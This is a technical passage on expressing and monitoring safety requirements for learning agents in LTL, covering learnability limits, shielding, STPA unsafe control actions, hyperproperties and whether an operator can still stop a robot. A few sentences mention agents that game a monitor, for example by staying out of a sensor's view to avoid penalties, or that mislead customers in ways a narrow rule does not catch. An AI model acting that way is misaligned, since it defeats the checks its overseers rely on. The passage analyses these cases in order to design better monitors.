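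They proved that an LTL requirement is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. "A stop within 3 steps of the start" is learnable, but none of R1 to R6 is. "Never reach q", a safety property, and "eventually reach h", a co-safety property, are both unlearnable. The negative result holds even for algorithms that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach it. Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that at least one safety requirement is not learnable, while this theorem settles the question for each LTL formula.

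### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two small environments with states g, h and q. A run starts in g, and once it enters h or q it stays there. The environments differ only in what the two actions do in g:

| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

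Whatever the agent does, the run eventually leaves g with probability 1. It therefore avoids q exactly when it reaches h, so the two requirements have the same probability of success. The best policy always takes a₁ in environment 1 and a₂ in environment 2, and it always succeeds, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

1. For any policy, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. If the run leaves g on a₁, the agent succeeds in environment 1 but would have failed in environment 2, and for a₂ it is the other way round. With ε below ½, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
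2. Until the algorithm samples a transition out of g, its data are equally likely in both environments. The policy it returns can't depend on which one it is in, so in at least one of them it is wrong with probability at least ½.
3. The probability that N samples contain no transition out of g is at least (1 − p)^N.
4. In one of the environments, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, it needs (1 − p)^N ≤ 2δ.

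We take logarithms and divide by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this gives roughly 2.3/p samples:

| p | Samples needed, at least | Time at 100 milliseconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 2 seconds |
| 0.001 | about 2,300 | 4 minutes |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million | 64 hours |
| 0.000000001 | about 2.3 billion | 7 years |

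Every row has three states and two actions, so a polynomial in the permitted quantities gives the same N for all of them. Whatever that N is, it is too small when p is small enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary by relabelling the states. Every such formula has a trace that repeats one stretch forever, where a different continuation could reverse the verdict after any number of repetitions. For R2, one such trace is ∅ ∅ ∅ …, which satisfies the rule although a movement could break it at any step. If g and h are labelled ∅ and q is labelled {move}, then obeying R2 means avoiding q, and the same bound applies. A finitary formula has no such trace, because its verdict can't change after a fixed number of steps.

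### The effect in practice

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. One test used the environment above with the requirement F h. They set p to five values between 0.1 and 0.001 and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each combination, they repeated the training until they had a precise estimate of how often the algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best.

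For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. The formula above implies that a success rate of 0.9 in either environment requires at least 16 samples at p = 0.1 and at least about 1,600 at p = 0.001. Yang and colleagues describe the measured growth in the number of samples needed as exponential. But each of their values of p was about a third of the one before, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential from one value to the next.

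A second test, in which an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with traps, gave similar results. Both tests used co-safety requirements, so the proof is the only evidence for safety requirements. In practice, an engineer who doesn't know p can't tell whether 100,000 samples are plenty or far too few.

### What a fixed horizon changes

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, trace the problem to how small probabilities add up over an unlimited run. Suppose the robot can drive at two speeds. At the first, the door stays shut. At the second, vibration shakes the latch open with probability p per step, which violates R1. The second speed is safe forever if p is 0, but a violation is eventually certain even if p is one in a million. Because such a tiny change in p moves the probability of satisfying R1 from 1 to 0, an estimate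 of p can't show that the second speed is safe unless it rules out every positive value.

Over 1,000 steps, the same latch has only about a 0.1% chance of opening. If the tolerance is 1%, both speeds are acceptable and the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. The requirement "never move while the door is open during the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, so the theorem's positive half applies. R2 and R3 also become finitary with a 1,000-step limit, as does R4 if the last alarms are still allowed their three steps.

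For finitary requirements, Yang and colleagues use an existing algorithm for problems with a fixed number H of steps. The bound on the number of samples has terms that grow with H³ and H⁴, so going from 1,000 steps to an eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps multiplies it by at least 23.8 million. The result also covers only the chosen period. If the best policy never breaks R1 and the agent's policy is within 1% of it per shift, the robot could still break R1 in one shift out of a hundred.

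Discounting has a similar effect, since it also makes distant steps count for less. Yang and colleagues conjecture that discounted LTL objectives are learnable for any fixed parameters. Such a guarantee would cover the discounted objective, not the probability of violation.

### Assumptions about the environment

For requirements without a time limit, a guarantee needs some prior knowledge about the environment, such as a lower bound p_min on its nonzero transition probabilities. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses such a bound to work out which transitions exist. If p_min is 0.001, a transition that exists stays unseen in n attempts with probability at most 0.999^n. After about 3,000 attempts without seeing it, the agent can rule it out with 95% confidence.

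However, the number has to hold for every transition, so a single rare fault determines it for the whole environment. The resulting bounds can also be enormous. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) analyzes how accurately one must learn the environment to certify that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. With p_min = 0.1 and a target at most five steps away, the allowed error is one part in 32 million, and it shrinks exponentially with the distance.

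Perez and colleagues instead assume that the user knows the recurrence time T. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which a run has visited every state of such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound must hold for every policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. After T steps, one can usually tell from the run so far what it will do forever. In the example with the latch, T grows as p shrinks, so knowing T means knowing something about p.

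Their algorithm, ω-PAC, builds a model of the environment as it goes:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and calls the pair "known" after k attempts.
2. In the model, known pairs have their observed frequencies, and every other pair leads straight to success.
3. It computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps and updates the counts.
4. It stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

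For a suitable k, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples is polynomial in the usual quantities and T. In one test by Perez and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had to keep revisiting two cells without getting stuck in a trap. With 12 states, four actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives about 71 million attempts per state-action pair, or up to 3.4 billion in total, to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best with probability at least 0.9. The runs took about 40 minutes, and every policy the researchers saw was optimal, so they suspect that k could be much smaller.

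If the user knows p_min but not T, a lemma in the same paper gives an upper bound on T. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 740 billion steps. This is a worst case, but a user who knows only p_min has no basis for choosing a smaller number.

Other work does without a bound on the number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit without knowing which transitions exist. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) also aims for optimality in the limit. Its algorithm works in stages, each with a PAC guarantee based on the current estimates of the environment's parameters. Such results show that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy, but an engineer can't use them to decide when to stop training.

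### Learning from violations

Even where an agent can learn a rule, it learns from a penalty by breaking the rule. If an action breaks the rule with probability 0.001, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average to see the first violation. Optimistic exploration makes this worse. ω-PAC treats an action as leading to success until the agent has tried it k times, so the agent may keep trying an action that leads into a trap.

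An agent that keeps exploring also continues to break the rule after learning it. Many programs choose a random action in a fixed share of steps. If that share is 10% and one of four actions breaks the rule, the agent breaks it in 2.5% of the steps where that action is available, no matter how accurately it has learned the penalty. In a simulator these violations only waste computing time, but in a real robot cell they may injure someone.

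### Shielding

A shield is a program that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). It has to look further ahead than the next step, because a violation may become unavoidable before it happens. Take a robot on this grid, with the rule that it must never enter the pit:

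| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| B | floor | ice | ice | pit |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay. On the floor, every move works unless a wall blocks it, in which case the robot stays where it is. On the ice, the robot slides one cell to the right with probability 0.1 and otherwise makes its chosen move.

To find the cells where the robot can no longer rule out a violation, we work backwards:

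1. Mark the pit, B4.
2. Mark B3, because every action there may end with a slide into B4.
3. Mark B2, because every action there may end with a slide into B3.
4. Stop, because every remaining cell has an action that cannot lead to a marked cell, such as staying put.

The shield then blocks every action that may lead from an unmarked cell to a marked one, namely "down" in A2, A3 and A4 and "right" in B1. The robot always has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions keep it in unmarked cells, so it can explore without ever breaking the rule. If the shield blocked only the move from A4 into the pit, the robot could still walk onto the ice.

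When a rule depends on earlier steps, the same computation runs on pairs of a cell and a monitor state. With the three-state monitor for R3, this grid would have 24 pairs, and a move could be forbidden when the monitor is in "scan owed" but permitted when it is in "free".

The computation requires a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities, and its result depends heavily on that list. If somebody can open the door of the robot cell at any moment, every movement may coincide with an open door, so a strict shield for R1 blocks all movement. The engineers would have to fit a lock that keeps the door shut while the robot moves, or accept some risk.

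### Allowing a small risk

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

From B3, the safest action is "up", which fails with probability 0.1. From B2, "up" leads to B3 with probability 0.1, and from there to the pit with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.01. This gives the risks of the four blocked moves:

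| Move | Leads to | Risk | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, right | B2 | 0.01 | blocked | permitted |
| A2, down | B2 | 0.01 | blocked | permitted |
| A3, down | B3 | 0.1 | blocked | blocked |
| A4, down | B4 | 1 | blocked | blocked |

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can be much larger. A robot that crosses B2 fifty times has a 39% chance of falling into the pit, even though every step onto the ice passed the test. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the shield a risk budget for the whole run. Each action uses up part of the budget according to its risk. With a budget of 0.05, the robot could cross B2 about five times.

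These calculations need the transition probabilities, and samples can't give them exactly. In the two environments of the learnability proof, someone building a shield for "never reach q" would have to know in advance which action leads to q. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes the need for an approximate model of the unsafe actions as the method's main drawback. Shielding is therefore consistent with the theorem, because it relies on people to provide the information that the theorem shows an agent can't reliably collect.

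Recent work tries to reduce how much they have to provide. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known and estimates their probabilities during training, each as an interval. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, which may prevent the exploration that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield permits it, so the agent can explore, but it will commit some violations that better data would have prevented.

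Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply the cautious reading to any LTL safety formula by combining the estimated environment with a DFA for the formula's bad prefixes. With high confidence, every policy the shield permits keeps the probability of violation below the chosen limit. The guarantee requires the user to know either the possible transitions or p_min, the same kinds of assumption that learning requires.

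### Violations during and after training

Pranger and Könighofer counted violations during training in two grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent had a 0.1 probability per step of slipping into lava on certain tiles. It received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agents had few violations and soon earned high rewards. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The penalty of −1 may have been too small to make a detour worthwhile.

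In the second world, the learner had to avoid another agent that patrolled the grid. With a threshold of 0, the shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably and kept clear of the patrol. Without a shield, the learner never found a good way to avoid the patrol, and the number of times it got caught rose steadily. The shield had a complete model of the grid in both worlds because the software generated the model from the environment. This can't be done for real machines. The current tool also has to list every state, which limits it to small models.

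Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields built from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. They used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man. Wherever they could build a cautious shield, it met the required probability of satisfaction, though with few samples the agents earned less reward, and in one Pac-Man variant no shield was possible. Agents using a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

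Each measurement used three repetitions of 15 test episodes. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 6%, so the tests can expose a bad shield but can't confirm that a shield meets a strict limit. The samples came from a simulator in which nothing blocked unsafe actions, so this method moves the violations to an earlier stage rather than removing them.

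The shield has to stay in place after training. The agent could never take the actions it blocked, so it learned nothing about their consequences. Without the shield, the agent might take one of them as soon as it seemed to lead to reward faster.

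## Hazard requirements outside the fragments

"Never leave an alarm unanswered" looks as if it belongs with R1 to R4. To turn it into a formula, we have to say what an unanswered alarm is: an alarm with no stop at that step or any later one, or alarm ∧ G ¬stop. Forbidding this gives

G ¬(alarm ∧ G ¬stop) = G(alarm → F stop)

so the sentence is R5, and its monitor stays undecided forever. The outer G is the "never". The inner G causes the trouble, because it makes the forbidden condition depend on the whole future. "Never lose contact with the base for good" has the same flaw, since it means GF contact.

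A quick test is to ask at which step a run breaks the rule. An engineer can point to the log line where a run breaks "never move while the door is open", but no line can establish that the alarm went unanswered, because a stop could still follow.

### The four types of unsafe control action

The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways a command can be unsafe: not issuing it leads to a hazard; issuing it leads to a hazard; an otherwise safe command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or a continuous command stops too soon or lasts too long. The handbook calls these categories "provably complete". Its example of an aircraft brake controller covers all four: the controller can fail to brake on landing, brake during takeoff, start braking too long after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

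Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, give LTL formulas for these types so that a model checker can test a controller against them. In the table below, c means that the context holds, and a means that the controller issues the command. "Each time c begins" covers step 0, if c holds there, and every later step where c changes from false to true. The rows for deadlines and order are not in their paper and have the forms of R4 and R2, respectively.

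| Type | Constraint | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | Do not brake during a normal takeoff | G(c → ¬a) | safety |
| Not provided, read as "at every step" | Brake throughout the landing roll | G(c → a) | safety |
| Not provided, read as "at least once" | Brake at some point in each landing roll | c U (c ∧ a), each time c begins | neither safety nor co-safety |
| Too late, with no delay allowed | Brake at the moment of touchdown | a, each time c begins | safety |
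| Too late, with a deadline | Brake within k steps of touchdown | G(c → a within k steps) | safety |
| Too early | Do not brake just before touchdown | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) | safety |
| Out of order | Open the water valve before the catalyst valve | ¬catalyst W water | safety |
| Stopped too soon | Keep braking until taxi speed | G((c ∧ a) → X(c → a)) | safety |
| Applied too long | Release the brake at taxi speed | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) | safety |

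The exception is the weaker reading of "not provided". If the landing roll ends without braking, the run so far is a bad prefix. If the roll went on forever without braking, there would be no bad prefix, because the braking command could still come. The safety closure therefore requires only that the context not end before the command. Landing rolls always end, so a monitor for the closure misses no violations. It would miss violations in a context that can last indefinitely, such as "while the warning light is on".

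The closure is awkward to obey, though, because the controller must act before the context ends and may not know when that will be. Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate controllers from their formulas. These controllers send the command at the first step of the context, so they satisfy the stricter "no delay" rule, which is a safety requirement.

Petzold and von Hanxleden's formula for "too early" restricts only the last step before the context begins, so it accepts {a} ∅ {c}, where the controller issues a short command two steps early. The ordering form ¬a W c would catch this. The "too early" formula also refers to the next step, so the verdict is still open after {a}, and if c begins at the next step, the environment completes the bad prefix. A monitor can report such a violation, but the controller cannot determine when it issues a whether one will follow. For that reason, Petzold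 and von Hanxleden leave this type out of their generated controllers.

Translating the types is easy to get wrong. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), which uses the doors of a train as its example, has these two rules:

- Too early: G((a → c) ∧ ¬(a U c))
- Too late: G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a))

Petzold and von Hanxleden object that both rules reject harmless runs, and in fact the rules reject almost every run. The formula a U c is true at any step where c holds, so the first rule forbids the context ever to occur. Since c can never hold, a → c forbids the command as well. The same argument applies to the second rule with the roles of a and c exchanged, so both rules are equivalent to G(¬a ∧ ¬c). No controller that ever issues the command can pass. Testing each formula on one run that ought to satisfy it would have exposed the mistake.

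The table covers commands, not their effects. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to loss of control over AI, points out that hazards can also arise when a correct command is not carried out properly. A robot with a failed brake satisfies R4 as long as its controller issues the stop command. The list needs a second rule about the effect, such as requiring the robot to be standing still within five steps of every stop command. This is another deadline, so it is also a safety requirement.

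### Requirements with no finite witness

Some requirements on a list will still be liveness requirements, either because an engineer wrote them that way or because nobody has filled in a deadline. Three forms are common, and each has a stricter version that a monitor can check:

| Requirement | Meaning | Safety requirement that implies it |
|---|---|---|
| G(alarm → F stop), R5 | Every alarm gets a stop eventually | A stop within k steps of every alarm |
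| GF scan | Scans recur forever | A scan in every stretch of k steps |
| FG ¬fault | Faults cease at some point | No fault after step N |

The safety closure of each of the three requirements is the set of all traces, so each implies only the safety requirement that forbids nothing. With no useful weaker version, an engineer has to monitor the stricter version or give up on monitoring.

The stricter version rejects some runs that satisfy the original. If the first alarm waits one step for its stop, the second two steps, the third three and so on, the run satisfies R5 but violates every fixed deadline. This can't happen if the robot and its surroundings together have a finite number of states, n, and every run of the system satisfies R5. If an alarm went unanswered for more than n steps, some state would occur twice during the wait, and the system could repeat the steps between those two occurrences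 forever without a stop. So every stop comes within n steps of its alarm, and a deadline of n steps rejects none of the system's runs. But n is usually far too large to be useful. Twenty components that can each be on or off have about a million states, and a million steps of 100 milliseconds last more than a day.

The deadline should therefore come from the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* leaves it blank, as in "more than TBD seconds after touchdown". *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) uses the estimated time from a fault to the resulting hazard as an upper bound on the deadline. Its monitor sits between an insulin pump and the pump's controller. The monitor checks each dose against rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical thresholds and time limits, and issues a corrective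 command if a dose looks unsafe. In simulations with 20 patient profiles, its success rate at mitigating hazards was 54%, so detecting an unsafe command early did not always leave enough time to correct it.

Suppose the robot cell's arm could reach a person 900 milliseconds after an alarm and needs 300 milliseconds to come to rest after a stop command. The command must then come within 600 milliseconds of the alarm, or six steps. If the controller needs up to two steps to process an alarm, any deadline from two to six steps is defensible.

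With a deadline of one step, the monitor reports violations by a controller that works as designed, and operators learn to ignore the monitor. A learning agent could not avoid the penalty once an alarm had gone off, so it could reduce its penalties only by causing fewer alarms, perhaps by staying out of the sensor's view. With a deadline of 15 steps, the monitor accepts a stop at step 12, although the arm could have hit someone at step 9. If the controller needed eight steps to process an alarm, no deadline would work, and the engineers would have to slow the arm down.

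The 900 milliseconds should be the shortest time to the hazard, not the average. The *STPA Handbook* describes STPA as a worst-case method, and a deadline based on the average would come too late whenever the hazard develops faster than average.

### Counting

The rule that a shop's agent must never have issued more refunds than there have been orders is a safety property. The first excess refund completes a bad prefix, because later orders don't change the fact that refunds once outnumbered orders. But no finite automaton can check the rule. Six refunds in a row break it if they follow five orders but not if they follow six, so the monitor must be in different states after five orders and after six. The same holds for any two different numbers of orders, so the monitor needs infinitely many states. Every LTL formula has a monitor with finitely many states, so LTL can't express the rule.

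A program can easily monitor this requirement by keeping a count that goes up by 1 for each order and down by 1 for each refund, and reporting a violation if the count falls below zero. It reports every violation at the step where it happens, as a DFA would. An undiscounted penalty of 1 at that step still makes the expected return equal to minus the probability of violation, because that result doesn't depend on how many states the monitor has. An agent that stores its values in a table needs a row for every possible count, but a neural network can take the count as an input.

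Two finite monitors come close to the rule from either side:

- "No refund before the first order", ¬refund W order, follows from the counting rule. Its monitor has three states, but it misses every excess refund after the first order.
- "Never more refunds than orders, and never more than N orders open" implies the counting rule. With one order or refund per step, its monitor has N + 2 states, but it also reports a shop that simply has a good week.

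The shop probably wants more than a correct total, since the count is still right if the agent refunds one customer twice and another not at all. The requirement "Every refund belongs to an order that has not been refunded yet" implies the counting rule and rules this out, but the monitor must then track which orders are open. A program can keep them in a list or run one small monitor per order. First-order logic, which the tool Agent-C uses for its rules, can state the requirement directly.

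All of these need the order number in each event. Ferrando observes that if it is missing, a cautious program can reject every ambiguous request, but this also rejects some legitimate ones.

### Comparisons between runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all runs it can produce. The system satisfies an LTL formula if each of its runs does, so removing runs can't make it violate a formula it satisfied before. If removing runs can break a requirement, then LTL can't express that requirement.

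Noninterference can't be judged by checking each run separately. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users can observe. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for which of the three it picks. An observer could see either value whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. Removing the runs in which the system picked 0 or 1 instead of the secret bit leaves a system that always outputs the secret, although each of its runs was also a run of the original, acceptable system.

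Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. An example for a robot cell is that the robot must move the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A recording of a single shift cannot show whether the robot meets this requirement.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, trace the limitation to the fact that LTL refers to only one run at a time. Their extension of LTL, HyperLTL, can name several. Ho, Zhou and Jones (2019) give an example that says, for any two runs of a system,

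G(same inputs) → G(same outputs)

This formula has the same problem as the unanswered alarm. Suppose two runs have had the same inputs so far but different outputs. The pair still doesn't violate the formula, because the inputs might differ later and make the left-hand side false. As a requirement on pairs of runs, it is therefore a liveness property. The weak until repairs it:

(same outputs) W (different inputs)

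This version requires the outputs to agree until the inputs first differ, so two finite recordings can prove a violation. It implies the original formula. For systems that accept any input at any time, the two versions are equivalent, because we could keep giving both runs the same inputs forever.

To monitor the repaired version, a program can compare each new run with stored past runs, or run two copies of the system side by side on the same inputs. For the two copies taken together, the requirement is an ordinary safety property with a three-state monitor. Either method can find violations but can't rule them out, because neither checks every pair of runs. Other hyperproperties require that a matching run exist for each run or pair of runs. Recordings alone can't refute these, because the missing run may be possible but not have happened yet.

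A rule about single runs can sometimes replace one that compares runs. Clarkson and Schneider's example is the safety property G(read → X G ¬write), which forbids a system from writing to the network after it reads from a file. If files are the only source of secrets and outsiders see only the network, this rule implies that no file's contents leak. But it also blocks every harmless message after the first file read, which is too restrictive for most programs.

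### Failure rates

"The robot breaks R1 in at most one shift in a million" is a requirement on probabilities. A robot that meets it may still break R1 today, so it excludes no single run and implies no requirement on runs. A proof that no run can break R1 would imply the probabilistic requirement, because the failure rate would then be zero.

Monitoring R1 still provides data for estimating the violation rate. If the true rate were p per shift, N independent shifts would all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To rule out a rate above p with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires about 3/p shifts without a violation. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million shifts. This would take about 2,700 years for one robot working three shifts a day, or 2.7 years for a fleet of 1,000, provided the software stays the same.

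When the monitor reports a violation of R1, it proves that the run broke R1, but not that the robot exceeds its permitted rate. An engineer who treats every report as a breach of the requirement enforces a rate of zero. During training, the constrained methods suit a requirement that limits a rate better than a fixed penalty does.

### Whether someone could still stop the robot

The requirement "the operator can always stop the robot" is about what could happen, whether or not it does. A run in which the operator never presses the stop button doesn't show whether the button would have worked.

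LTL can't express the requirement that an operator can always stop the robot, as the test with removed runs shows. If the operator can stop a robot at any step, removing every run in which it stops leaves a robot that nobody can stop. Each of its runs was possible before, so it satisfies every LTL formula that the original robot did. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) can express the requirement because they quantify over possible futures. The CTL formula AG EF stopped is true when every reachable state has at least one continuation that leads to a stop.

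Even this formula may be too weak, because a robot that stops only if its battery fails satisfies it. The operator needs a command that stops the robot no matter what the robot and the rest of the cell do.

With a model of the robot, we can turn this back into a safety requirement. Zhou and colleagues divide a system's states into a safe region, a hazardous region and a region in between, where at least one command can still bring the system back to safety. We can compute all states from which the operator's command is certain to work, using the same backward marking as for a shield. The labelling function then sets a proposition *stoppable* in these states, and the monitor checks G *stoppable*. If the model is right, this formula fully captures the original requirement. If the model omits, for example, that the brake fades when hot, the monitor will still accept states in which the operator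 cannot stop the robot.

Without a model, an engineer can monitor what happens when somebody does press the button:

G(press → robot still within k steps)

If the operator can always stop the robot within k steps, this rule holds. The reverse is not true, because a robot with a disconnected button also satisfies the rule until someone presses the button. If the list also requires a weekly test press, a broken button can go unnoticed for about a week at most, though each test shows only that the button worked in the situation in which it was tested.

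### Averages and rates

Contracts for computer services often set limits on averages. Clarkson and Schneider list the mean response time, the percentage of requests served within a set time, and the percentage of time the system is available. A limit on any of these is an ordinary requirement on traces if it applies to each run separately, and a hyperproperty if it applies to all runs together. Suppose 99 runs each have a mean response time of 0.5 seconds and one has a mean of 20 seconds, with the same number of requests in each run. The mean over all runs is about 0.7 seconds, which meets a limit of 1 second, although users in the slow run waited 20 seconds on average.

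If runs go on forever and requests keep coming, the limit on each run's long-run mean is a liveness property. However slow the responses have been so far, enough fast ones can bring the mean back down. Three stricter requirements have finite witnesses:

- The mean so far must never exceed 1 second. The monitor needs only the total response time and the number of responses, but these can grow without limit. The rule is harsh at the start, since a first response of 1.2 seconds already breaks it.
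- Every response must come within 1 second. This is R4's form and needs no averaging, but it removes the tolerance that the average was there to provide.
- The mean over any 100 consecutive responses must not exceed 1 second. The monitor can forget older responses, but it reports a bad stretch even if the long-run mean is fine.

A window like the last one can also limit faults. "At most 3 faults in any 100 consecutive steps" implies that faults occur in at most 3% of steps in the long run. Because the window has a fixed length, the rule is a safety property that LTL can express. Its automaton is large because its states must distinguish the positions of recent faults in the window. For at most m faults in any n steps, the smallest DFA has one state for each way of choosing m things out of n, plus the violated state. With m = 3 and n = 100, it has 161,701 states. A program can check the same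 rule by storing the step numbers of the last three faults.

Fixed blocks need fewer states. If the count restarts every 100 steps, about 400 are enough, one for each combination of position and count. But the monitor accepts six faults in a row if three fall at the end of one block and three at the start of the next.

An average may be the wrong kind of requirement for a hazard. If the controller must answer 95% of alarms in time, it can ignore the other 5%, and these could be the alarms for people inside the fence. R4 implies the 95% rule and is simpler to monitor. An average makes more sense when single events do little harm and only their accumulation matters, as with wear on a gearbox.

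### Requirements with no computable label

"Never mislead the user" has the simplest form, G ¬misled, which is an invariance requirement with a two-state monitor. The only difficulty is evaluating the proposition "misled", because nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a message misleads its reader.

Even deciding whether a statement is true, which would only be a first step, lacks a specification. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking, none of which formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form. Checking "unemployment is falling", for example, requires choosing a country, a period and a measure, and different choices can lead to different verdicts. Fact-checking organisations also use different verdict scales. One has six levels and another has five, the last of which is "uncheckable",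 and there is no agreed way to convert one scale into another.

Fact-checkers also correct their published verdicts when new evidence appears, and Kekatos and colleagues found no formal specification of this step either. A monitor's "violated" verdict is final, so it doesn't fit a label that someone may later revise. The proposition would at least have to refer to a fixed moment, as in "the message contradicts the records available when the agent sent it".

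A true message can also mislead. For example, an agent might correctly tell a customer that a parcel left the warehouse on Monday but omit that it came back on Tuesday. Whether this gives the customer a false belief depends on what the customer already knew, and no log contains that information.

What remains is to monitor narrower rules whose labels a program can compute. One is that the agent may report a refund as sent only if the payment system has recorded it:

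G(says_refunded → O refunded)

If reporting a refund that never happened always misleads the customer, then every violation of the rule against such reports also violates "never mislead". The value of *refunded* has to come from the payment system. As Ferrando says of approvals, a model's statement that something is approved is not evidence that it is. The rule doesn't cover other ways of misleading someone, so an agent rewarded for sales and penalized only for false refund reports still has a reason to use them.

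A stricter rule would let the agent send only messages from a list that people have checked, but the agent would then lose most of what makes a language model useful. The rule implies "never mislead" if no message on the list could mislead anyone in any situation, which is plausible for "Your order number is 4711" but much less so for advice.

Between these two, an engineer can have a person or a second language model judge each message and use the judgment as the label. The monitor then checks the requirement "the judge never objects". Neither this requirement nor the original implies the other, because the judge can miss a misleading message or object to a harmless one. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that automated checkers supply a separate record of what they have established and on what grounds. With such a record, a person can at least review an objection before anyone acts on it.
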